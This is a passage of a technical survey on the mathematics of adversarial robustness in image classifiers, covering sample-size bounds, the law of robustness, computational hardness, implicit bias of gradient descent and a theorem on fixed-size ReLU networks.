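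A small version of their construction has 300 images of ships that lie far apart. Each classifier in the class labels every image "ship" except 100 secret images, each within the perturbation radius of a different ship. There is one such classifier for every choice of 100 ships, and no two classifiers share a secret image. The source draws only from the 200 ships at which one particular classifier is stable. A learner that has seen 100 of these cannot tell which half of the remaining 200 ships belongs to the source. Whichever classifier it picks from the class is unstable at 100 ships. On average at least 50 of those belong to the source, so the expected robust accuracy is at most 75%. If such constructions of every size are joined into one class, no number of examples is enough to guarantee high robust accuracy.

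A majority vote solves this task. No image is secret for two classifiers, so a vote among any three of them returns "ship" everywhere. The vote is perfectly robust, but it lies outside the class. Montasser and colleagues prove that voting works for every class with finite VC dimension v and every threat model. Their learner finds robust classifiers for many small parts of the sample and combines them by majority vote. For a robust error of η, it needs on the order of v·v*/η examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where v* is the dual VC dimension. This dimension is roughly proportional to v for linear classifiers but can be almost as large as 2^(v+1) in general. With v = 300, 2^(v+1) exceeds 10⁹⁰, so the general bound has no practical use for large networks.

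Developers who train a network against perturbations usually fix an architecture and output one network of that architecture, which makes them proper learners. The theorem implies that a finite VC dimension alone cannot guarantee that such training works, even if they find the network with the best robust accuracy on the training data. A guarantee must also use facts about the weights, the threat model or the source of the data. The theorem does not show that such training fails on photographs. The obstacle also depends on which networks the class includes. A vote among three networks is itself a larger network, and a developer could have chosen a class that includes it from the start.

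One such further fact is that computers have finite precision, so a network of a given size has finitely many versions. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves that if a finite list of candidates contains a robust classifier for the task, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose one candidate has no robust error. A candidate with a robust error above 1% passes n independent tests with probability below 0.99ⁿ, so testing is likely to eliminate all the bad candidates once the length of the list times 0.99ⁿ is small. The network with 308,310 weights from the beginning, stored at 32 bits each, has at most 2^9,865,920 versions, and about 680 million images would eliminate every bad one with 99% confidence. That finite number is enough for a proper learner, but it is more than ten thousand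 times the size of CIFAR-10. For the family of Gaussian tasks, Bubeck and colleagues obtain an upper bound of order d examples, so the number needed there lies between order √d/log d and order d.

### Weights needed for a smooth fit

A larger architecture contains more functions, including smoother ones. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on the size needed. Suppose a function with p adjustable weights fits n training examples with d features each, and fits them more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. With high probability over the sample, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

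√(nd/p),

apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on how far below the noise level the fit goes. The theorem has several assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws, and their labels are numbers between −1 and 1.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value at almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy it, and a mixture of a limited number of such distributions is also allowed.
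- The inputs do not fully determine the labels. The remaining noise has variance σ² > 0, and the average squared error on the training data must be below σ².
- The function changes smoothly with its weights, and the weights are at most polynomially large in n and d. Otherwise a single weight with enough digits could encode an entire catalogue of functions.

The Lipschitz constant is measured in the ℓ2 norm, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1. For deep networks, the bound also shrinks with the square root of the number of layers, unless there is a limit on how much the layers together can magnify changes in the input.

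The proof uses a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random signs. A function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on the inputs, so the chance that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a class with p weights contains about eᵖ noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless L is at least of order √(nd/p).

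CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. ImageNet has 1.28 million images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so nd is about 1.9 × 10¹¹. If the assumptions held and the constants were 1, a network with 25 million weights would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and 88 on ImageNet. The network would need about nd weights to bring this bound down to 1.

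Under the law, a smooth fit requires nd weights, but having that many does not ensure one. Training may still produce a large network with an enormous Lipschitz constant. Even a smooth fit may be useless on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) numbers suffice for a smooth fit by placing a bump at each training input. The bump's height is the input's label, and it falls to zero at distance 1. The resulting function only stores the training set. On a high-dimensional sphere, new inputs are about √2 away from every training input, so the function outputs zero for them regardless of their labels.

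High robust accuracy may also require fewer than nd weights, because the Lipschitz constant depends partly on regions without images and a classifier does not have to fit the noise. For MNIST, nd is about 4.7 × 10⁷, yet Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which networks with about 200,000 weights reached roughly 90% robust accuracy. They suggest replacing d by an effective dimension between 15 and 150, since digits vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. This gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ weights, which is closer to the experiments. By the same reasoning, they estimate that robust ImageNet networks need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ weights, while existing networks at the time had at most 10⁹. They call the whole discussion highly speculative. The ImageNet estimate assumes 14 million images, and the usual training set of 1.28 million would reduce it about tenfold.

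Later work covers other input distributions and losses. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any bounded distribution of inputs, but its bound is only √(n/p), which for CIFAR-10 falls below 1 when the network has more than 50,000 weights. The paper also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) for fitting functions of any size, which for CIFAR-10 is about 1.004. Das and colleagues have extended the law from squared error to a broad family of losses that includes common classification losses, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

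### Network size and new inputs

Bubeck and Sellke's law concerns the fit to the training data. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) also study new inputs in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They prove that a ReLU network with about Nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can be correct and stable at all N training examples from two well-separated classes. For some tasks, stability on new inputs requires a number of weights that grows exponentially with d, even when a linear classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs.

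In the construction, each of the first d − 1 features takes one of K evenly spaced values. The last feature is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below for the other. A linear classifier can use the last feature alone, but a tiny perturbation moves that feature across 1/2. A stable classifier must instead use the other features, and because the construction labels their combinations arbitrarily, it has to store the label of every combination. With 3,072 features and a spacing just above 16/255, K is 15 and there are more than 10³⁶⁰⁰ combinations. A network cannot store an arbitrary table far longer than its list of weights. The lower bound on the network's size is roughly the sixth root of the number of combinations, which is above 10⁶⁰⁰.

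People couldn't learn this table from a sample either, because knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict another. Photographs have regularities that let people label new ones, so the theorem is weak evidence about photographs. Li and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that limited network size explains why networks trained against perturbations are much less robust on test images than on training images. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) applies a related idea to empirical risk minimisation. If perturbed data are harder to fit than the original data, the trained network may rely on simple features and have low robust accuracy.

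Smaller networks can be enough when the data are low-dimensional. Li and colleagues prove that if the inputs lie on a suitably regular k-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional space, stability on that surface requires a network size at most exponential in k, with an additional factor of log d in the exponent. They cite evidence that about ten numbers can describe an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels. However, their definition of stability on a surface counts only perturbed images that also lie on the surface, and ordinary pixel changes usually move an image off it. They also prove that some tasks on such surfaces need a network size exponential in k. For k = 10, d = 784 and classes as far apart as those in MNIST, this lower bound is below 1, so it doesn't rule out any network size.

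### Stable classifiers that are hard to find

Testing 2^9,865,920 networks one by one is impossible, however few images the tests require. A faster search might exist, but for some tasks there is good reason to think that none does. (Whether an algorithm can compute suitable weights even with unlimited time is a separate question.)

Most training methods use the data only through averages, such as the average slope of the loss. The statistical-query model describes such methods as algorithms that can query the average of any bounded function over the source and receive an answer with a small error. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task with d features that a simple linear classifier solves accurately. A moderate number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier for this task, but every statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries in d to find one, even if the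 errors in the answers are exponentially small. The classes differ clearly only within a hidden random subspace, and even there many of their averages match those of a normal distribution. One additional feature reveals the label, so the task is easy unless an attacker changes that feature.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a cryptographic assumption to prove a barrier for all fast algorithms. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits. Suppose one class contains random strings of 1,000 bits, the other contains strings generated from 500-bit seeds, and an extra feature again reveals the label. Once an attacker overwrites that feature, a classifier has to distinguish the generated strings from the random ones.

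A stable classifier for this task exists because generated strings are rare. It labels a string "generated" whenever the string is within 50 changed bits of a possible output. The label is correct, and stays correct after up to 50 bits are changed, for every generated string and for all but about two in 10¹¹ random strings. Computing the label by brute force requires checking 2⁵⁰⁰ seeds, so the paper uses a generator with a secret key, two large prime numbers, that lets its owner recognise the outputs quickly. A modest number of examples is enough to determine the key in principle, but a fast learner that achieved useful robust accuracy on all such tasks would refute the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is standard in cryptography.

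Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, identified a weakness in this construction. The key's owner can recognise only unaltered outputs, so they have to try every way of undoing the attacker's changes. Three changes among 1,000 bits can be made in about 170 million ways, and ten in more than 10²³. The paper's own construction adds an error-correcting code, which stores the information redundantly so that the key's owner can repair damaged strings. It tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits and needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) exist.

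Computational hardness can also hinder the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, a 2019 paper, describes a classifier whose adversarial examples exist but are hard for an attacker with limited computing power to find. The classifier is still unstable at inputs that have adversarial examples nearby.

All these hard tasks are artificial. Their data contain a hidden secret and an added feature that reveals the label, and nobody has shown that photographs contain anything similar. Degwekar and colleagues prove a partial converse: any task that has a fast robust classifier but no fast way to learn one would provide a one-way function. They would be very surprised if image classification turned out to be a source of cryptography, and suggest that for natural tasks researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Their converse counts a task as hard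 only if a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. Image classification could be hard in a weaker sense, and even a learning algorithm that counts as fast in theory could require too much computation to run in practice.

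## What ordinary training produces

Ordinary training can fail to find a stable network even when one exists and is easy to describe. Developers train most networks with some form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. A large network can label all its training images correctly with many different settings of the weights, and gradient descent is more likely to reach some of these settings than others, a tendency called implicit bias. Researchers first studied it to explain why trained networks do so well on new images, but since 2022 several proofs have shown that it can also lead to unstable networks.

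### Small weights and large margins

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify images as "ship" (label +1) or "frog" (label −1) using a single score N(x), which is positive for "ship". The logistic loss for an image x with label y is log(1 + e^(−yN(x))), which is never zero. Once the network labels every training image correctly, scaling up all its weights lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their proportions can converge.

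Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, build on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about where the proportions settle. It concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If gradient flow reaches a loss low enough that every training label is right, the proportions converge to those of a network that satisfies the first-order conditions of this problem:

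minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image i,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all weights. Solving it means getting a score of at least 1 on the correct side for every training image with the smallest possible weights, or equivalently the largest margin for weights of a given size. The images with the smallest margins contribute most to the loss, which is why training works mainly on them. The first-order conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, do not guarantee an optimum, so training may settle on a network that is not the best solution even locally.

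The conditions do fix the form of the weights. If hidden unit j has outgoing weight vⱼ, its incoming weights are

wⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ vⱼ sᵢⱼ xᵢ.

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if image i activates the unit and 0 if it does not (exactly at the threshold, it can be anything in between). λᵢ is never negative, and it is zero unless yᵢN(xᵢ) = 1. So a unit that pushes the score towards "ship" is a weighted sum of the ships that activate it, minus a weighted sum of the frogs that do.

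In a linear classifier, a large margin relative to the size of the weights means a large distance from the boundary between the labels, but in a ReLU network a large relative margin can conflict with a large distance.

### An example with 100 clusters

Suppose images come in 50 kinds of ship and 50 kinds of frog, and each kind forms a tight cluster around a centre. The 100 centres μⱼ have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, so any two are √2 apart. No classifier can therefore be correct and stable at every centre for radii above √2/2, or about 0.71. For an image x, let uⱼ = μⱼ·x, which is 1 at centre j and 0 at every other centre.

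One suitable network has a hidden unit with output max(0, 2uⱼ − 1) for each kind of ship and frog. Its score is the sum of the ship units' outputs minus the sum of the frog units' outputs. At the centre of a ship cluster, that cluster's unit outputs 1 and the others output 0. A perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes every uⱼ by less than 0.5, so that unit's output stays positive, the others stay at 0, and the label stays "ship".

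Another network needs only two hidden units, one for all ships and one for all frogs:

N(x) = max(0, Σ uⱼ over ships) − max(0, Σ uⱼ over frogs).

It also gives a score of 1 at every ship centre and −1 at every frog centre. Lowering uⱼ by 0.01 for every kind of ship and raising it by 0.01 for every kind of frog is a perturbation of length √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. At any ship centre, the first sum falls from 1 to 0.5 and the second rises from 0 to 0.5, because each adds up 50 changes of 0.01. The score is then zero, and a slightly longer perturbation in the same direction changes the label to "frog". The same perturbation works for all 50 kinds of ship, and its reverse works for all 50 kinds of frog.

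With k kinds, the averaging network fails at a distance of 1/√k. For 2,500 kinds this is 0.02, while the network with one unit per kind withstands any change smaller than 0.5. But averaging needs much smaller weights, because a single unit handles all the ships. With 100 kinds, the squared weights add up to about 28 for the averaging network and about 447 for the stable one, when each unit's weights are rescaled to be as small as possible without changing its output.

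### Proofs for trained networks

Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow on a finite training set leads to this kind of instability. Their theorem covers m training inputs of length √d in d dimensions, with at least a fraction c of them in each class. The inputs must be nearly at right angles to each other, and m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product xᵢ·xⱼ between two different inputs. If d = 3,072 and the inputs are exactly at right angles, m can be at most 1,024.

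Every network with one hidden layer that satisfies the KKT conditions then has a single vector z, a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, that flips the network's answer when subtracted from any training input with label +1 or added to any with label −1. The length of z is at most of order √(d/(c²m)). If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, m is proportional to d, and both classes are well represented, this bound is constant, while the inputs have length √d.

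The proof first shows that every training input scores exactly 1 or −1. Because the inputs barely overlap, the formula for wⱼ implies that subtracting z from a ship cannot raise the output of any unit that pushes towards "ship". The same shift increases what enters every unit that pushes towards "frog". The first part of the shift switches all of these units on, and the rest lowers the score by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or less.

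A stable network of the same kind exists, with one hidden unit for each training input. If no product between two inputs exceeds qd in absolute value, for some q below 1, unit j can compute

max(0, (2xⱼ·x/d − 1 − q)/(1 − q)).

The expression after the comma is 1 at input j and at most −1 at all other training inputs. A perturbation of length (1 − q)√d/4 changes it by at most 1/2, so no unit switches on or off and every label stays the same.

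The instability theorem holds for any starting weights and any number of hidden units. A larger network therefore does not help here, although Bubeck and Sellke's law suggests that stability may require a very large one. In experiments with 100 to 1,000 dimensions (d), Vardi and colleagues also used far more training inputs than the theorem allows, up to d^1.5, or about 32,000 for d = 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still flipped the network's classification of at least 92% of the training inputs. The perturbation's length barely changed as the number of hidden units varied from 100 to 8,000.

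These results concern training inputs, but Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove a similar theorem for new inputs in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data come from k normally distributed clusters, each with one label, whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Given at least k·(ln d)² training inputs, little more than the number needed to sample every cluster, any network that satisfies the KKT conditions labels nearly all new inputs correctly. But a single perturbation changes its answer on nearly all of them, and the length of this perturbation is at most of order √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the less common label's share of the clusters. A network with one unit per cluster is equally accurate and withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

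The dangerous perturbation is a multiple of Σ yⱼμⱼ, so it depends only on the clusters and works against every network that gradient flow could reach. This fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that perturbations computed for one network often fool another. Frei and colleagues point out that if the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier built from the same training set is stable up to a distance of order √d. In that case the training data are enough to build a stable classifier, but gradient flow does not produce one.

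The assumptions are restrictive at realistic sizes. In 3,072 dimensions, the theorem covers at most nine clusters, even when the centres are exactly perpendicular with length 55 and noise moves each input only about 1 from its centre. With so few clusters, an order-of-magnitude bound gives little information about the actual length of the perturbation. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters.

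### Learning clusters separately

Both theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training, but training can approach that limit very slowly. If the distance to the limit shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, therefore analyse gradient descent over a finite number of steps. Assuming exactly perpendicular cluster centres, small random starting weights and fixed outgoing weights, they prove that each hidden unit's incoming weights approach an almost equally weighted average of cluster centres. The resulting network is vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k), although another network of the same kind could withstand perturbations of order √d.

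More detailed labels provably solve the problem. If the training labels name the cluster, such as the kind of ship, the network learns the clusters separately. Merging its answers into "ship" and "frog" then gives a classifier whose stability is of the best possible order. More detailed labels also improved stability in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but someone has to know the subclasses and supply the labels.

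Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two labels and change the hidden units instead. A unit with weights w outputs max(0, w·x)ᵖ/‖w‖^(p−1), which is the ordinary ReLU output when p = 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ReLU output by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. In the example with 100 clusters, the average of the ship centres has a cosine of only 0.14 with each of them, so with p = 3 a unit pointing in this direction outputs 98% less at each centre than an ordinary ReLU unit would. To compensate, the averaging network would need weights whose squares add up to about 1,414, while a network with one such unit per kind needs only 200. The network with smaller weights is therefore now the stable one. At p = 2 the two networks tie. Min and Vidal prove that the corresponding classifier with separate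 clusters withstands perturbations of almost 0.71, the best possible radius.

The claim that training finds this classifier is a conjecture. Min and Vidal prove part of it for the early phase of training, while the weights are still small, on a training set that consists of the exact centres. With p = 1, units that point close to the average direction stay close to it, whereas with p ≥ 3, no unit outside a small neighbourhood of that direction can enter it. Their simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions is consistent with the conjecture. The important hidden units learned only the two averages with p = 1 and all ten centres with p = 3.

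The mechanism is less clear on real data. Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, so each digit was a subclass. Larger values of p gave higher accuracy under attack and slightly higher ordinary accuracy. But the hidden units did not learn the individual digits, so something other than the proposed mechanism may explain some of the improvement. Raising p too far also makes the units respond to almost nothing, and training stalls.

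### Networks with random weights

Networks also have adversarial examples before any training. The simplest case is a linear classifier on d-dimensional inputs with random normal weights w. The score w·x is typically about as large as ‖x‖, and the length of w is about √d, so the boundary is about ‖x‖/√d from x. For 3,072 dimensions, that is about 1.8% of the input's length.

The theorem that supported the linear explanation extends to many deeper random networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proves that, in random ReLU networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before, following the slope of the score from almost any input leads to an adversarial example within the same distance, up to logarithmic factors. For random networks with one hidden layer, *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers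 neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that a single step along the slope is enough.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) extends the single-step result to other kinds of hidden unit and to networks with several layers. Montanari and Wu note that concentration of measure can explain why adversarial examples are so widespread, but not why such a simple search finds them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves the single-step result for random convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. The proof requires the number of layers to be constant and the layer widths not to grow too quickly.

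None of these results depends on training data, so flaws in the data cannot be the only source of instability. For these architectures, most settings of the weights produce unstable networks, including the random settings from which training starts. But the architecture does not make instability inevitable, because the stable network with one unit per cluster has the same architecture as unstable networks of its size. These theorems also do not show that instability persists after training.

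### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from "non-robust features" in the image data, patterns that predict the label well but that small perturbations can reverse. People do not recognise these patterns, but training only for accuracy encourages a network to use them.

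In their best-known experiment, they chose a random new label for each image in a standard training set, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinarily trained network output that label, and stored the perturbed image under it. A photograph that still looked like a ship might be labeled "frog", and most labels in the new set looked wrong to people. A new network trained on this set still classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance. In a second version, instead of choosing labels at random, they gave every class the label of the next class, so that what people see in the images was consistently misleading. The new network still did better than chance.

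The earlier toy task with one reliable feature and 3,071 weak ones shows how this is possible. Each input gets a random new label, and every weak feature is shifted by 0.1 towards that label. Only the weak features then predict the new label. A learner that multiplies each input by its new label and averages the results gives the reliable feature a weight near zero and the weak features equal weights. This classifier is 99.7% accurate on unaltered inputs, although half of its training labels were wrong.

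*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a 2020 philosophical study, concludes from such results that these features are useful for predicting the labels of natural images and are not merely accidents of one training set. The features could also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since different networks trained on similar images would learn the same ones.

Nakkiran's reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), disputes that this explains all adversarial examples. Experiments by Vardi and colleagues support him on this point. The researchers assigned the training labels by coin toss, so no feature could predict a new input's label, yet the trained networks still had small adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another explanation: a network represents more features than it has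 dimensions, so their directions overlap.

The cluster theorems also show that fragile features in the data only partly explain instability. The direction Σ yⱼμⱼ is a non-robust feature because it predicts the label of nearly every new input, but a small perturbation reverses the prediction. The same data also contain the individual cluster centres, from which a network can build a stable classifier. Training determines whether the network relies on that direction or on the centres.

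The theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues show that gradient flow on the logistic loss does not always find a stable network, even when the architecture contains one and the data are sufficient to identify it. They concern ordinary ReLU networks and a close idealisation of the usual training algorithm. Montasser and colleagues' result is broader because it applies to every proper learner, but it requires a specially constructed class of classifiers. The proofs for gradient flow cover only networks with one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular data, and Vardi and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open question. These proofs also assume training on unperturbed inputs, so they do not apply to training against worst-case perturbations.

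## Why a perfect score on the data does not show stability

The theorems on gradient flow describe the networks that one training method reaches. Two other theorems hold for any training method. They show that a network can label every training and test input correctly and still be severely unstable. Bastounis and colleagues published the first as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in November 2025. In it, the chosen architecture is too small to be stable on all the data. Bastounis and a larger group of colleagues published the second in 2023. In that one, the architecture does contain a stable network, but that network scores no better on the data than an unstable one.

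### A task that outgrows every fixed network

The 2021 theorem concerns inputs with at least two features, each between 0 and 1, and labels 0 and 1. For any perturbation size ε, however small, there is a source of data on which every ReLU architecture, whatever its number of layers and units, fails once the training and test sets are large enough for that architecture. Some network of the architecture labels every input in these sets correctly, but every network of the architecture gives a wrong answer within ε of some of them. A network of a different size labels all of these inputs correctly and stays correct under sufficiently small perturbations.

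In symbols, let f(x) be the correct label of x. Let N₁, …, N_h be the numbers of units in the hidden layers, and let G = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…(N_h + 1). Choose a failure probability p and a number q of inputs. If the training and test sets together contain

n ≥ C · max{p⁻³, (qG)^(3/2)}

independent draws, where C is a constant, then with probability above 1 − p:

- Some network φ of this architecture satisfies φ(x) = f(x) at all n inputs. It therefore minimises every loss that is zero only when outputs and labels agree exactly.
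- For every network φ̂ of this architecture, there are at least q different inputs x in the sample and a single perturbation η, smaller than ε, such that |g(φ̂(x + η)) − f(x + η)| ≥ 1/2 for all q of them. Here g can be any function that only rises or only falls, such as a threshold on the output. The perturbation changes at most two features.
- Some other ReLU network ψ satisfies ψ(x + η) = f(x + η) at all n inputs whenever the ℓ∞ norm of η is at most (Cm/p)⁻⁴, where m is the size of the larger of the two sets.

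The source depends on ε but not on the architecture. The theorem needs only two features, whereas the theorems based on concentration of measure need many dimensions to make the perturbations relatively small.

### The proof

The correct label depends only on the first feature, x₁. It is 1 if ⌈a/x₁⌉ is odd and 0 if it is even, where ⌈t⌉ means t rounded up to a whole number and a is a constant between 1/2 and 1. With a = 1, the label changes at x₁ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the inputs fall into stripes that become narrower towards zero.

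The source produces only one point in each stripe. The second feature, x₂, reveals the label, because it is a small number δ when the label is 1 and zero when the label is 0. Any further features are zero. For the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, δ is ε/2. One version of the source begins like this:

| Point | x₁ | x₂ | 1/x₁, rounded up | Label | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 19.1% |
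| 2 | 0.400 | δ | 3 | 1 | 19.1% |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.222 | δ | 5 | 1 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 0.182 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3.7% |
| 6 | 0.154 | δ | 7 | 1 | 3.7% |

More than half of all draws come from the first four points, but the shares then fall slowly, and about 8% of draws come from beyond the 200th point.

A single hidden unit is enough for a perfect score. The "shortcut network" max(0, x₂/δ) outputs exactly 1 at every point with label 1 and exactly 0 at every other point, so its accuracy is 100% on the training set, the test set and all future draws. But changing x₂ by δ, half the permitted perturbation, flips its classification of every point, so its robust accuracy is zero.

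Other networks of the same architecture could also use x₁. To show that they fail too, the proof sets x₂ to zero everywhere. The correct labels don't change, but all the points now lie on a line and their labels alternate from each point to the next. Along this line, a hidden layer of N units can bend the network's output at most N times, which gives at most N + 1 linear pieces. Each further layer can divide every existing piece in the same way, so a network with several hidden layers has at most G pieces.

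On one linear piece, the output only rises or only falls, so it crosses the threshold of 1/2 at most once. If the piece contains six neighbouring points with labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the network gets at least two of them wrong. Once the sample contains many more alternating points than G, some piece must contain a run like this, whatever the weights are.

The proof uses a sample with more than 6qG changes of label, which forces at least 2q errors. At least q of the misclassified points have the same correct label, so one perturbation produces all of these q errors. If that label is 1, the perturbation subtracts δ from x₂. If it is 0, the perturbation leaves x₂ unchanged. In both cases it can also shift x₁ slightly within the stripe, so there are infinitely many such perturbations.

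The exponent 3/2 in the sample size comes from how the shares in the table fall. With these shares, n draws hit on the order of n^(2/3) different points, so collecting on the order of qG different points takes on the order of (qG)^(3/2) draws.

The stable network ψ does not use x₂. Its hidden units build a separate bump over x₁ for every stripe with label 1 that might occur in the sample, so the network grows with the amount of data. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a stable and accurate ReLU network must have "variable dimensions". They also connect x₂ to the predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues studied in images.

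The argument relies on the output being piecewise linear. Bastounis and his co-authors note that their techniques also work for some other piecewise linear units, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. The abstract of the 2021 preprint made the claim for neural networks in general, but the journal version restricts it to ReLU networks.

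### How much data the theorem requires

The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant C, but the conditions in its proof require C to be at least about 4 million. The next table shows the number of draws required for q = 1, which means a failure near a single input. The table omits the p⁻³ term, which alone requires a million times C draws for 99% confidence.

| Hidden layers | G | G^(3/2) | Draws required if C is 4 million |
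|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 100 units | 101 | 1,015 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Two layers of 100 units | 10,201 | 1.03 million | 4 × 10¹² |
| Ten layers of 1,000 units | 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The constant is probably far larger than necessary. About 1.3 million draws from the source typically hit 21,000 different points, and at least about half of the neighbouring pairs among them have different labels. Two layers of 100 units cannot reproduce that many label changes, so a constant only slightly above 1 seems to be enough for one failure.

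Even with C = 1, the theorem would cover only small networks on datasets of ordinary size. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 training and test images, so G could be at most about 1,500, which allows two layers of 38 units. Ten layers of 1,000 units would require 10⁴⁵ draws, more than any conceivable dataset could provide. Because G is only an upper limit on the number of pieces, real networks might fail on smaller samples, but the theorem does not show that they do.

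The third part of the theorem guarantees very little stability. With C = 1, p close to 1 and 50,000 training inputs, the stable network tolerates changes of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Standard 64-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by less than about 10⁻¹⁶. The network built in the proof would also have about five billion hidden units, although deeper networks might need far fewer.

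The radius shrinks so quickly because of the task. Among n draws, the most remote point is typically around number n², and the stripe around point k is about 1/k² wide. The narrowest stripe in the sample is therefore about n⁻⁴ wide, and no classifier can keep the same label past its edges and still be correct.

This also complicates the comparison between the fixed architecture and the stable network. The theorem fixes ε first, while the stable network's guaranteed radius shrinks as the sample grows. On a large sample, the stable network may therefore also fail under some perturbations of size ε. It still classifies correctly under the perturbation used in the proof, because its output does not depend on x₂ and the shift in x₁ is tiny. Comparing both networks under all perturbations of the same size requires an ε no larger than the stable network's guaranteed radius. The feature x₂ then takes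 values such as 10⁻¹⁹, which no image format with 8 bits per value can record.

### What a network of fixed size can still achieve

The theorem guarantees errors near at least q inputs, which may be a very small share of the sample. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units can do well on data from the same source. Its output bends at each of the first 100 points, zigzagging between 0 and 1 to give the correct label at the first 101. It outputs 0 at all later points, which is correct for every second one. Those later points are rare, so the network is correct on about 95% of draws. It ignores x₂ and tolerates any change in x₁ of up to 0.00004, so its robust accuracy at that radius is also about 95%.

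For ε = 0.00004, the shortcut network, which fits into the same architecture, has a robust accuracy of zero on this source. With 1,000 hidden units instead of 100, the zigzag network reaches a robust accuracy of about 98%, but at a radius about a hundred times smaller. A large enough sample still contains q points where this network fails, as the theorem implies.

Bastounis and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that there is "no remedy within the standard DL framework", where DL means deep learning, because developers fix the architecture before they train. They say this applies even to training against worst-case perturbations. The second part of the theorem covers every network with that architecture, however a developer finds its weights. So according to this paper, no training method can make a network of fixed size both correct and stable at every input in a sufficiently large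 sample. The No-Free-Lunch theorem is weaker in this respect, because the task on which a learning algorithm does badly may differ from one algorithm to the next.

They also infer that worst-case training will reduce a network's performance if it increases its stability. This does not follow for partial improvements. A network with 100 hidden units can use 99 of them to produce a large score at each of the first 98 points, positive or negative depending on the label, and a score of zero at the points beyond them. The remaining unit adds x₂/δ. At the first 98 points, the large scores outweigh any permitted change in x₂, while at the other points x₂ determines the answer. Like the shortcut network, this network labels every draw correctly, but it is much more stable, remaining stable on about 89% of draws at a radius of 0.00004.

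More training data can also make the problem worse by increasing the number of different inputs that fail. If the training set grows while the architecture stays the same, every network eventually fails next to inputs it was trained on. But the share of draws that fail need not increase. The zigzag network with 100 units fails on about 5% of draws whether the sample contains a thousand inputs or a billion.

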